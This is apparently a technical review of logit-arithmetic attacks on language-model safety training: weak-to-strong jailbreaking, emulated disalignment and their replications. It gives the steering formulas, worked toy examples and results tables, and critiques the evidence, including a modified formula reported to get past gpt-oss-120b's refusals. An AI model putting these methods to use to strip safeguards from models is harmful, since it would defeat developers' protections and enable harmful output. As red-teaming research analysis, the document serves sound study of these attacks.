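$$e^{(1-k)\,(H_k(a) - H_k(b))}$$

Here $H_k(a)$ is the Rényi entropy of the possible continuations after $a$, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over them. Tomihari and Sato also showed that adjusting only the next token's probabilities can't in general close this gap without information about the continuations. Reversing a pair of models gives the same structure, except that the correction depends on how far the two models' continuations diverge.

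Multiplying probabilities token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who were both. They generated 200 completions and scored them with both methods, rescaling the per-token products at each token. They compared these scores with the probabilities GPT-2 gave when the prompt asked directly for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.958 for the whole-completion scores but only 0.090 for the per-token scores. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to generic openings such as "a", which are likely under both prompts but often lead to poor completions such as "a great guy", and too little to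 "Carl Sagan".

One way to correct the error is to keep the sums that rescaling throws away. In the A and B example, multiplying the per-token probabilities of Ax and Ay by 1.333 and leaving B unchanged gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing these by their total of 1.2 recovers the exact reversal. Sequential Monte Carlo applies this idea to long text. It extends many partial responses in parallel, weights each one by its running product of sums, and regularly replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. With enough partial responses, the result approaches the exact distribution.

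*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that samplers meant to reproduce the whole-response distribution did not do so accurately with a realistic amount of computing. Greater accuracy may not always be worth the extra computing. In an experiment from *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which combined several predictions of one model's answer, the correction mostly changed the wording and had little effect on performance. An attacker who only wants a model to stop refusing may likewise lose little by working token by token, though this experiment did not test refusals.

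### Rare tokens and excessive strength

As the "NetMessage" example showed, ratios between very small probabilities are unreliable. Training does little to make a base model distinguish a probability of one in ten million from one in a billion, but dividing by one instead of the other changes the result a hundredfold.

Reversal is especially vulnerable to this because it divides by the aligned model's probability. Suppose the base model gives an odd token a probability of one in 10,000, and the aligned model gives it one in a billion. The token's weight at $\alpha = -1$ is $(10^{-4})^2 / 10^{-9} = 10$. If the two models agree about everything else, the other tokens' weights add up to about 1, so the odd token gets about 91% of the probability. Reversal boosts the token by the same amount whether training suppressed it for being harmful or for being nonsense.

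Mitchell and colleagues tested how much this mattered for ordinary steering. They started from a small chat model, as in the regrouped formula. They then applied the ratio of the large base model's probabilities to the small base model's, but only to the chat model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8. For the remaining tokens they set the ratio to 1, leaving the chat model's probabilities unchanged before renormalization.

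| Ratio applied to | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| Top 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| Top 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| Top 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

They describe the results as mild improvements, but errors fell at only one of the three settings and rose at the other two. Exploding ratios evidently did little damage. One likely reason is that the chat model already gave strange tokens such low probabilities that even a large ratio left most of them unlikely. The test used $\alpha = 1$, and the danger grows with $\alpha$ because the formula raises the ratio to that power, so a ratio of 1,000 becomes a million at $\alpha = 2$.

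As $\alpha$ increases, the target model's own probabilities matter less. In the limit, the formula always picks the token with the highest ratio, however low its probability under the target model. *ProxyThinker* (2025), which uses a small reasoning model to steer a larger one on problems with images, tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.5. Every setting up to 1.0 noticeably improved performance. Towards 1.5, performance fell back to that of the small model alone.

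Strengths above 1 also extend the formula past the trained model, into behaviour that no training run has tested, whereas strengths between 0 and 1 mix two distributions that training produced. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies realignment to image generators, shows that the formula can then fail mathematically, because it combines bell-shaped distributions and the result may no longer have a valid spread. A language model's probabilities always remain valid, but the text can still deteriorate, as it did with Zephyr. Zhou and colleagues saw a related effect in their attack, where harmfulness first rose with the strength and then fell.

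### When the small pair gives the wrong correction

Steering a large model with a small pair also assumes that the small pair's logit difference can stand in for the one that fine-tuning would have made in the large model (*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025). Better sampling can't help if this assumption is wrong. The small pair's reward may be a poor guide to what training would have done to the large model, for instance because the large model already had some of the behaviour.

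Suppose a large base model opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time, and real safety training would raise this to 90%. Training raised the small model's rate from 30% to 90%, which multiplied its odds by 21. Applying that factor to the large model's odds of 4 to 1 gives 84 to 1, or 98.8%, so the steered model would open with "Sorry" more often than either trained model. It would do so too rarely if training had changed the small model's odds by less than it would change the large model's.

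The imperfect correlation that Fu and colleagues found between two Qwen3 models suggests that a small pair is usually only a rough guide to the effect of fine-tuning a larger model, though it can still be useful. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to steer Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from a different developer, and the steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small OLMo chat model. If the two models in a pair come from different families, the log-probability difference also includes their other differences, and Zhou and colleagues found that such mixed pairs generally worked less well for their attack.

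Two published bounds limit the errors, though neither covers the attacks well. Chijiwa and colleagues studied using a reward developed with one base model to steer another. If the KL divergence between the base models is at most $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the steered models is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This assumes a limit on how far the largest value of $e^r$ can exceed the average, which a single very large ratio could violate. The bound also applies to one prediction at a time, so errors can build up over a long response. It is tightest when the large base model closely resembles the small one, but then there is little reason to use the large one. It also doesn't limit how far the steered model can be from a large model that was actually fine-tuned.

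Shi and colleagues bounded the loss caused by real training not quite reaching the optimum. Suppose that, for every response, each trained model's log-probability is within $L$ of the ideal model's, and that the divergence of the starting model from each trained or ideal model is at most $C$. Combining the trained models then lowers the reward after the KL penalty by at most $2e^{C}L$, which is about $40L$ when $C = 3$. The theorem assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to one, so it doesn't cover reversing a reward or using a strength above 1. It also applies to whole responses, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that generating token by token may give worse results. For the per-token step in their attack, Zhou and colleagues cite only a loose bound from robotics research.

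They did, however, compare steering with real training. They trained one series of models to be safe, with $1/\beta$ ranging from 1/8 to 8, and another to be harmful, using the same reward with its sign reversed. They then used steering to reverse each safe model and measured the safety of the responses with a separate reward model. Over most of the range, steering produced more harmful responses than training did, even at a steering strength of 1. This is possible because training is also an imperfect way to reach the optimum.

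At the weakest penalties, where the safe models had moved furthest from the base model, steering fell far behind. The steered responses became short, which limited the harm they could do, and only low strengths such as 1/4 remained effective. Zhou and colleagues suspect that thorough optimisation for harmfulness requires adapting whole responses, which a per-token method can't do. The A and B example is consistent with this, since the sums that rescaling discards grow as the two models move apart. Exploding ratios could also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

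## Weak-to-strong jailbreaking: a small unsafe model steers a large safe one

Steering passes on whatever change separates the two small models, whether or not that change is an improvement. In January 2024 Zhao and colleagues posted an attack built on this, weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. The target is a large aligned model that refuses harmful requests. The small pair consists of an aligned model and a copy of it that has lost its refusals. The attack applies the difference between the two to the large model:

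$$\tilde{P}_i \propto P_i^{\text{large safe}} \left(\frac{P_i^{\text{small unsafe}}}{P_i^{\text{small safe}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This is the same formula as in *DExperts* and proxy-tuning, but with three different models. Zhao and colleagues compare the small unsafe model to a tugboat turning a cruise ship. Their main experiments target Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 2 70B Chat. The small safe model is Llama 2 7B Chat, and the unsafe one is the same model after fine-tuning on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers.

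### A worked first token

Suppose the response to a harmful request can start with one of only three tokens: one that begins a refusal, one that begins an answer, and one that could lead to either. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the attack works.

| First token | Large safe | Small safe | Small unsafe | Unsafe ÷ safe | Large × ratio | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
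| Refuse | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.056 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| Comply | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.240 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Other | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.210 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The small safe model is eight times as likely to refuse as to comply, and the small unsafe model is twelve times as likely to comply as to refuse. The unsafe model's odds of complying rather than refusing are therefore 96 times the safe model's. The large model is initially 22.5 times as likely to refuse as to comply. Multiplying its odds of complying by the same factor makes it about four times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the probability of a refusal falls from 0.90 to 0.11. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the factor is $96^{1.5}$, or about 940, and the probability of a refusal falls to 0.014.

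A target that refuses more firmly requires a larger $\alpha$. If the large model gave the three tokens probabilities of 0.999, 0.0004 and 0.0006, the same small pair would lower the probability of a refusal to 0.93 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.61 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 0.15 at $\alpha = 2$. An attacker can raise $\alpha$ further, but this also increases the errors from rare tokens.

Once the response is under way, the two small models often give similar probabilities for the next word. Suppose both give three possible words probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, while the large model gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The ratio between the small models' probabilities is then 1 for every word, and 1 to any power is still 1, so the steered probabilities are the same as the large model's. Zhao and colleagues found that their safe and unsafe models differ most in the first few tokens, so they expect the small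 pair to steer the response past the refusal and the large model to write most of the rest.

Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, give a theoretical reason why this formula should work. They treat each model as predicting the token that would have come next before safety training. The large model is better informed than the small unsafe one but is biased towards refusing, while they assume the small unsafe one is unbiased. They also assume that the small safe model's probabilities match the large model's on average, so that comparing the two small models reveals the bias. Under these assumptions, steering at $\alpha = 1$ raises the average log-probability of the correct token by at least the KL divergence of the small unsafe model from the small safe one, and no other rule can guarantee more. In the worked example the divergence is 1.37, which corresponds to roughly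 a fourfold rise in probability.

Lu and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the small models depart from them. The firmer target above is one such case, because it refuses with a probability of 0.999 and the small safe model with a probability of only 0.80. The small models therefore underestimate the bias, and the correction is too weak.

### Results on Llama 2

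Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench and on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 questions covering ten kinds of malicious intent, such as fraud, sabotage and defamation. They compared it with attacks that change the prompt, the sampling settings or the weights. These are their AdvBench results, with success in percent by the refusal-phrase test and the Harm Score from a reward model:

| Attack | 13B success | 13B Harm Score | 70B success | 70B Harm Score |
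|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| Prompt suffix found by automated search | 25.4 | 2.45 | 56.2 | 3.06 |
| Harmful opening words placed in the prompt | 31.2 | 2.32 | 3.4 | 0.98 |
| Request nested in fictional scenes | 32.4 | 2.44 | 2.1 | 0.72 |
| Best of 20 temperatures | 94.0 | 2.54 | 80.3 | 1.84 |
| Fine-tuning the target itself | 93.7 | 3.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Weak-to-strong, α = 1.5 | 99.4 | 3.85 | 99.2 | 3.90 |

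On MaliciousInstruct the attack succeeded 99% of the time on the 13B model and 100% on the 70B model.

The automated search was a fairly easy baseline to beat, because Zhao and colleagues optimised one suffix against two Vicuna models and then reused it on Llama 2. A search against Llama 2 itself might well have done better. The temperature attack had an advantage, because it generated a response at each of 20 settings and kept the one that scored best, while weak-to-strong used a single setting. The temperature attack still produced much less harmful text, especially from the 70B model. Its inventors also reported that it never succeeded when a system prompt was included. Weak-to-strong succeeded at least 96.5% of the time with a system prompt, even at $\alpha = 1$.

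Fine-tuning the 13B model on the same 100 examples came closest to matching steering. Steering beat it by six percentage points on AdvBench and had a higher Harm Score on MaliciousInstruct, 4.29 against 3.47 for fine-tuning. On Vicuna 13B, though, fine-tuning scored slightly higher for harm on AdvBench. Zhao and colleagues suggest that steering has the advantage because $\alpha = 1.5$ amplifies the contrast between the small models, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such setting. They did not fine-tune the 70B model, so the comparison is missing for the case that motivates the attack, where avoiding fine-tuning matters most.

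The attack also worked on samples from two broader benchmarks, SALAD-Bench (330 requests in 66 categories) and SORRY-Bench (450 requests in 45 categories). It raised the success rates on the 13B model from 13.9% and 12.8% to about 96%, and reached about 97% on the 70B model. When 200 questions were translated into French and Chinese, the attacked 13B model answered about 95% in each language. Without the attack, the rates were already 38.0% for French and 78.5% for Chinese. However, the unattacked French responses had a Harm Score of only 0.90, below that of the English refusals on AdvBench, so many of those counted as answers were probably refusals that the phrase list missed.

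AdvBench contains duplicates and near-duplicates, so a success rate of 99.2% on its 520 requests is less precise than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues tested only a selection of 50 for this reason. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between attacks are therefore meaningless, but the difference between 0.2% and 99.2% is far too large for the duplicates to matter.

The check against human judgement is weaker than it appears. Crowd workers rated 100 responses from the attacked 13B model, and their judgements of whether the attack had succeeded matched the phrase test's results every time. But nearly all of those attacks succeeded, so a test that counted every response as a success would have matched almost as often. The workers' harmfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the reward model's scores and 0.47 with GPT-4's. These correlations are moderate, though Zhao and colleagues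 call them strong, and they leave a lot of room for error in comparisons between attacks with similar scores.

### What the large model adds

Anyone who can run this attack already has a small model that answers harmful requests, so the attack is only worthwhile if the large model's answers are better than the small one's.

Zhao and colleagues report that they are more harmful:

| Model | AdvBench Harm Score | AdvBench GPT-4 score | MaliciousInstruct Harm Score | MaliciousInstruct GPT-4 score |
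|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small unsafe 7B alone | 3.36 | 3.47 | 3.14 | 3.66 |
| Steered 13B | 3.85 | 3.84 | 4.29 | 4.09 |
| Steered 70B | 3.90 | 4.07 | 4.30 | 4.22 |

Most of the gain already appears with the 13B target. Moving from 13B to 70B adds almost nothing to the Harm Score and 0.13 to 0.23 to the GPT-4 score. If the large model's knowledge were the main cause, we would expect a bigger difference between the two. Some of the gain may instead come from the amplification, since the experiment compares targets steered at $\alpha = 1.5$ with an unamplified small model. Steering the small safe model at $\alpha = 1.5$ would separate the two causes, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

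It is also unclear how much a higher score matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the scale with the beginnings of two answers to a question about tax fraud. GPT-4 gave the small model's answer a 4 and the 70B model's answer the maximum of 5. The second is more direct, but the printed part contains little beyond the statements that people commit tax fraud by filing false returns or none at all, and that the authorities look for them.

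Zhao and colleagues conclude that the large model doesn't simply repeat what the small one would have written. They compared the two models' answers to the same requests using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that researchers use to grade translations. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.21, where 1 means identical. They note that a translation needs about 0.3 to count as reasonably similar to its reference.

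This rules out little more than word-for-word copying, since two independent answers to the same question would also share few long sequences of words. The answers scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on a measure of similarity in meaning, so their content was much the same. Neither measure has a baseline, such as the similarity between two answers from the small model, so it is hard to tell whether these values are high or low.

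Questions with known answers make a better test, because a small model can't supply answers to problems it can't solve. Lu and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse maths questions. They steered it with an ordinary 8B chat model, which answers such questions, and an 8B model trained to refuse them. The table shows the percentage of 300 competition problems that each model answered correctly, at three levels of difficulty.

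| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that answers | 61 | 37 | 10 |
| Large model, steered at every token | 73 | 56 | 26 |
| Large model, steered for the first 40 tokens | 70 | 51 | 13 |
| Large model without the refusal training | 70 | 52 | 22 |

With steering at every token and $\alpha = 1$, the large model solved far more problems than the small model steering it, so in this case the ability clearly came from the large model. It solved about as many as it did without the refusal training, and its lead of three or four points over that unrestricted version could be chance.

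The third row shows what Lu and colleagues take to be the original version of the attack, which steers only the beginning of the response. It did much worse on the hardest problems, mainly because only 66% of the responses reached a final answer. The rest were refusals or ran out of space. The responses that reached an answer were right about 20% of the time, close to the unrestricted model's 22%.

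This is the best evidence that weak-to-strong steering can release a large model's own abilities, but it is indirect evidence about harmful requests. Training a model to refuse maths is a simple experimental modification, and a developer's safety training may be harder to undo.

### What the small unsafe model has to be like

The attack can also work with much smaller models. Zhao and colleagues repeated it on Llama 2 70B using Sheared-LLaMA, a version of Llama 2 7B cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. The safe and unsafe small models together had 3.7% as many parameters as the target, and the attack succeeded on 74.0% of AdvBench requests. Zhao and colleagues give no Harm Score for this experiment, so it is not known whether the answers were as detailed as those obtained with 7B models.

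The unsafe guide's training matters more than its size. An attacker could avoid fine-tuning by using an ordinary base model as the guide. With Llama 2 7B Base, the success rate on AdvBench was only 39.8% for the 13B target and 35.7% for the 70B target. On MaliciousInstruct it was 37% and 35%. Zhao and colleagues call these rates high and say they show that the attack is effective without a fine-tuned model. The rates are well above the starting rate of about 1%, but far below the 99% in the abstract, which depends on a guide trained to comply.

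The likely reason is that this is proxy-tuning in reverse. Subtracting the small pair's chat training from a large chat model should give something like the large base model, which has little tendency either to refuse or to answer. The fine-tuned guide is a chat model further trained to comply, so it differs from the small safe model mostly in whether it refuses, and the large model still tends to answer questions.

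The figures for the base guide on the 13B target also seem inconsistent. GPT-4 gave the responses an average score of 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the 60.2% of responses that failed the phrase test were refusals with a score of 1, the others would need to average 7.1, which is impossible. Either the average covers only the successful responses, or the phrase test counted many harmful responses as refusals and the 39.8% success rate is too low. For three of the prompt attacks on the 70B model, the table also gives average GPT-4 scores between 0.31 and 0.51, below the minimum of the scale.

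### Models that hardly refused to begin with

Zhao and colleagues say in their abstract that they evaluated five models from three organisations and raised the rate of misaligned responses to over 99%. This is accurate, but for three of the five the rate was high before the attack. On AdvBench, in percent:

| Target | Success without attack | Success with attack | Harm Score without attack | Harm Score with attack |
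|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 99.4 | 1.12 | 3.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.2 | 99.2 | 0.77 | 3.90 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 67.7 | 99.2 | 2.47 | 4.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 85.0 | 100.0 | 2.81 | 4.31 |
| InternLM 20B | 92.1 | 100.0 | 3.51 | 4.99 |

The attack made the answers of Baichuan, Vicuna and InternLM considerably more harmful, according to the reward model. But these models had few refusals to overcome, so the results provide little evidence about whether the attack can defeat firm refusals. For InternLM, the small unsafe model scored 4.89 by itself, almost as high as the steered model's 4.99. The main evidence that the attack defeats safety training therefore comes from two sizes of one model family, both trained by Meta with similar methods.

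Some newer models still have weak refusals, but this is no longer typical. According to *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), without an attack, Qwen3 8B responded safely to 99.0% of AdvBench requests, Qwen2.5 7B to 94.8%, and DeepSeek 7B Chat to only 54.8%.

### Newer models

All five targets date from 2023. The experiments don't support Zhao and colleagues' claim, in a summary for general readers, that the attack could make "even the most advanced models" produce unsafe content over 99% of the time. The most advanced models of the time were closed, and the attack needs access to the model's scores. Their one test on a newer model used Llama 3 70B, from 2024, with a jailbroken Llama 3 8B as the guide. The attack succeeded on over 95% of the MaliciousInstruct questions, with a Harm Score of 3.74, compared with 4.30 for Llama 2 70B.

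Two other groups have since run the attack on newer models, with much more varied results. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own attack in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a smaller model from each target's family on harmful examples and measured success by checking responses for refusal phrases. The table gives the success rate in percent on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, followed by GPT's average rating of harm on AdvBench from 1 to 5.

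| Target | AdvBench success | HarmBench success | AdvBench GPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.1 | 83.5 | 2.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.7 | 88.5 | 1.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 68.8 | 81.0 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.9 | 52.0 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.8 | 43.0 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.7 | 8.5 | 1.07 |

On Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, the attack succeeded on 45.0% of HarmBench requests. It still got past the refusals of Llama models most of the time, but it mostly failed on Gemma 2 27B and on AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5. Even where it succeeded, the answers received low harm ratings. Llama 3.1 70B's answers averaged 1.95, while Zhao and colleagues reported 4.07 for Llama 2 70B with a similar rating prompt. On Qwen2.5 14B, the attack did no better than forcing the response to open with an agreeable phrase, which succeeded 21.5% of the time.

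These figures probably understate what the attack can do. Qian and colleagues had no particular reason to optimize a competing method. They chose $\alpha$ for each target to balance success against fluency, and sampled from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 1.0. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9, which excludes rare tokens with extreme ratios. This difference could explain why the steered Llama 3.1 8B often wrote gibberish in several languages. Its successful responses had a perplexity of 838, meaning each token was on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 838 equally likely ones. Perplexity was 19 for the attack that Qian and colleagues proposed, which considers only ten likely tokens at each step.

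In a second baseline, Qian and colleagues steered each target with the difference between a small, untuned base model and its aligned version. The attack succeeded on 77.9% of AdvBench requests for Llama 3.1 70B, about twice the rate for Llama 2 70B in the earlier experiments, although the average GPT score was only 1.77. The two groups used different models, steering strengths and sampling settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

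Lu and colleagues ran the other replication and judged success with a classifier instead of a phrase list. They targeted Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025 with more extensive safety training. Their guides were smaller models from which other people had already removed the refusals. Steering worked on Llama 3.3, but on gpt-oss-120b the success rates of both the original attack and the plain formula applied at every token stayed below 30%.

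Lu and colleagues did get past the refusals of gpt-oss-120b with a modified formula, which reached the same success rate as the small unsafe model alone. The formula still multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio for tokens that the unsafe model makes less likely. For tokens that the unsafe model makes more likely, it adds a multiple of the difference in probability instead. They made this change because multiplication is unstable for very small probabilities, but the firmer target from the worked example suggests another reason why it helps. With probabilities of 0.999, 0.0004 and 0.0006, the original formula at $\alpha = 1$ leaves a 93% chance of refusal, because multiplying a tiny probability by six still leaves it small. The modified formula reduces the chance of refusal to 6% and gives the complying token a probability of 0.62, nearly all of which comes from the small models.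 The large model's own probabilities hardly matter at that position, so giving the complying token a tiny probability no longer prevents the attack.

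## Emulated disalignment: reversing safety training with a base and an aligned model

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs a small model that already answers harmful requests, and it works best when the attacker has trained one. Emulated disalignment, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in August 2024, uses only models that developers have already released. It starts with a base model and pushes its output probabilities away from those of the model's aligned version. The steered model can produce harmful text more often than the base model does, so the attack does more than cancel the safety training.

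### How the reversal works

The aligned and base models together encode an implicit reward for safe responses, and the attack imitates training the base model to earn as little of it as possible. At each step the next token comes from the distribution

$$\tilde{P}_i \;\propto\; P_i^{\text{base}} \left(\frac{P_i^{\text{base}}}{P_i^{\text{aligned}}}\right)^{\alpha} = \frac{(P_i^{\text{base}})^{1+\alpha}}{(P_i^{\text{aligned}})^{\alpha}}$$

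Because $\alpha$ is positive here, tokens that safety training made less likely gain probability, and tokens that it made more likely lose it.

Suppose the response to a harmful request can open with a refusal, with something neutral or with something harmful. With invented probabilities and $\alpha = 0.5$, the attack works out as follows:

| First token | Base | Aligned | Base ÷ aligned | Weight | Reversed |
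|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.107 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.79 | 0.668 | 0.34 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 1.162 | 0.60 |

Each weight is the base probability times the square root of the ratio, because $\alpha$ is one half. Sampling in proportion to these weights makes the harmful opening twice as likely as under the base model and thirty times as likely as under the aligned model.

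Suppose the developer trains the aligned model harder, so that it gives the harmful opening a probability of only 0.0002 and the neutral one 0.2998. It still refuses 70% of the time. The ratio for the harmful opening rises from 15 to 1,500, its weight rises tenfold, and its reversed probability becomes 0.94. A user who talked to the two aligned models would hardly notice a difference, but reversing the safer one gives the attacker a much more harmful result. Zhou and colleagues built the attack on the intuition that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing that effort.

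### The test on four model families

The main experiments used four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. In three pairs, the base model had learned only to predict text. These pairs were Llama 1 and Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, and Mistral and Mistral Instruct. In the fourth pair, the base model was Alpaca, which already follows instructions but has no safety training, and the aligned model was Beaver, a version of Alpaca that its developers made safer with reinforcement learning.

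Zhou and colleagues took 200 queries labelled harmful and 200 labelled safe from each of three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations; ToxicChat, which comes from real chatbot users; and a set that OpenAI built to test its moderation system. They generated responses of up to 256 tokens with five random seeds, and used OpenAI-Moderation and Llama-Guard to classify every response as harmful or not.

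To get answers from the base models, the team put each query into a template that an assistant's reply would naturally continue. The template also described the assistant as malicious. The aligned model in the formula kept its ordinary prompt, so the difference between the two models reflects their prompts as well as their training.

The proper comparison is therefore with the base model under the same malicious prompt, which is the attack at $\alpha = 0$. The team also gave the malicious prompt to the aligned model alone. In a further test, they replaced the aligned model in the formula with a second copy of the base model, prompted to be helpful and harmless. The table gives the percentage of responses flagged, averaged over all queries and both classifiers.

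| Family | α | Aligned model alone | Base model alone | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 0.3 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 2.0 | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

The attack produced the most harmful text in every model family. Llama 2 Chat alone produced almost no harmful text when given the malicious prompt, but subtracting its log-probabilities raised the base model's harmful rate from 21.3% to 37.0%.

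According to the abstract, the attack doubles the harmfulness of base models. In these results, only Alpaca's rate at least doubled, rising by a factor of 2.1. The other three rates rose by factors of 1.6 to 1.8.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

An average over safe and harmful queries also hides where most of the change took place. Separating the published rates gives these percentages:

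| Family | Harmful queries, base | Harmful queries, attack | Safe queries, base | Safe queries, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 31.7 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 | 32.1 | 45.8 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| Mistral | 27.1 | 38.1 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
| Alpaca | 42.0 | 62.2 | 12.8 | 53.0 |

The attack raised the rate of harmful replies by between a third and a half on harmful queries, and by a factor of roughly three to four and a half on safe ones. So even for Alpaca, the doubling depends on harmful replies to safe queries.

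Zhou and colleagues had not expected this, because in theory reversing the reward on a safe query should mostly make the answer less helpful. They suggest that the malicious prompt leads the base model to produce a few harmful words early on, so that both models are then continuing what already looks like a harmful conversation, and reversing the reward pushes the rest of the answer toward harm. In one of their examples, a harmless question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving received a tirade against Americans, which both classifiers flagged.

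Abuse of this kind is harmful, and somebody could use the attack to produce it in bulk. The experiments show that the attack makes a base model more offensive and more willing to discuss harmful subjects. But the two classifiers don't measure whether the model's answers would help someone carry out a dangerous request, so the experiments don't show that the attack makes the model more useful to a criminal.

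The paper also reports that the attack had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because both classifiers scored the same 24 sets of responses. All five exceptions are OpenAI-Moderation scores on harmful queries. The base model contrasted with itself scored higher in four of them, and the aligned Mistral model with the malicious prompt scored higher in the fifth. For Alpaca on OpenAI's own queries, OpenAI-Moderation flagged 60.3% of the attack's responses and 76.8% of the self-contrast's. Llama-Guard, which also takes the query as input, flagged 84.2% and 76.8%, so the classifiers rank the two methods in opposite order.

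### What the aligned model contributes

The difference between a malicious and a benign prompt accounts for a good part of the attack's effect, and the rest requires a model with safety training. The self-contrast, which uses only the prompts and no safety-trained model, achieved 14% of the full attack's increase over the base model for Mistral, 43% for Llama 2, 55% for Llama 1 and 67% for Alpaca.

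A base model with a short benign prompt may be a poor imitation of an aligned one. To test this, the team added five queries with safe answers from GPT-4 to the benign prompt. They did this for the three model families whose base models can learn from such examples, which excluded Alpaca. The self-contrast improved only slightly and stayed well below the full attack. The aligned model evidently contains information about what to avoid that the five examples don't provide.

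In the same experiment, the base model alone became about as harmful as the standard attack when the malicious prompt contained five harmful questions and answers. The answers came from an earlier run of the attack on Llama 2, but a person could also write them. An attacker with a base model can therefore reach a similar harmful rate by prompting, without any aligned model. Adding the same examples to the full attack made it more harmful too, so using the aligned model still increased the harm.

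The two models also need not belong together. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, which allowed the team to combine every base model with every aligned one at $\alpha = 0.6$. These are the average harmful rates in percent:

| Base model | Alone | Minus Vicuna | Minus Llama 2 Chat | Minus Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 31.8 |
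| Alpaca | 27.4 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 |

Every combination was more harmful than the base model alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that pairs from one family generally work better, but this is mostly because Beaver did badly with the two base models outside its family. Llama 2 Chat was the best or nearly the best partner for all three base models. It is the one aligned model of the four that they describe as explicitly optimised for safety, which fits their idea that a safer model gives an attacker more to reverse. The evidence for this is weak, since the comparison includes only three aligned models.

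This table also suggests that the main results understate how effective the attack is on Llama 2. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the pair reached 42.2%, almost exactly double the base model's rate, compared with 37.0% at 0.3. The team chose a strength for each family early in the project, by trial and error with fewer than 50 queries of their own, and warned that better tuning could give higher rates.

### Emulated over-optimisation

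As $\alpha$ increased, the harmful rate typically rose at first and then fell in all four model families. The same happened with Llama 2 pairs of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In one published example, the response was most harmful at $\alpha = 0.3$, became repetitive at 0.6 and broke down into rows of asterisks at 1.0.

Zhou and colleagues call this emulated reward over-optimisation, by analogy with real training that exploits flaws in a reward. The flaw here is that the reversal rewards garbled and repetitive text as well as harmful text, because alignment made both less likely.

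Adding a nonsense token to the first toy example shows how the harmful share can rise and then collapse. Suppose the base model gives this token a probability of 0.001, taken from the neutral token's probability, and the aligned model gives it 0.000001.

| α | Refuse | Neutral | Harmful | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.499 | 0.300 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.339 | 0.591 | 0.016 |
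| 1 | 0.009 | 0.138 | 0.698 | 0.155 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.347 | 0.629 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.935 |

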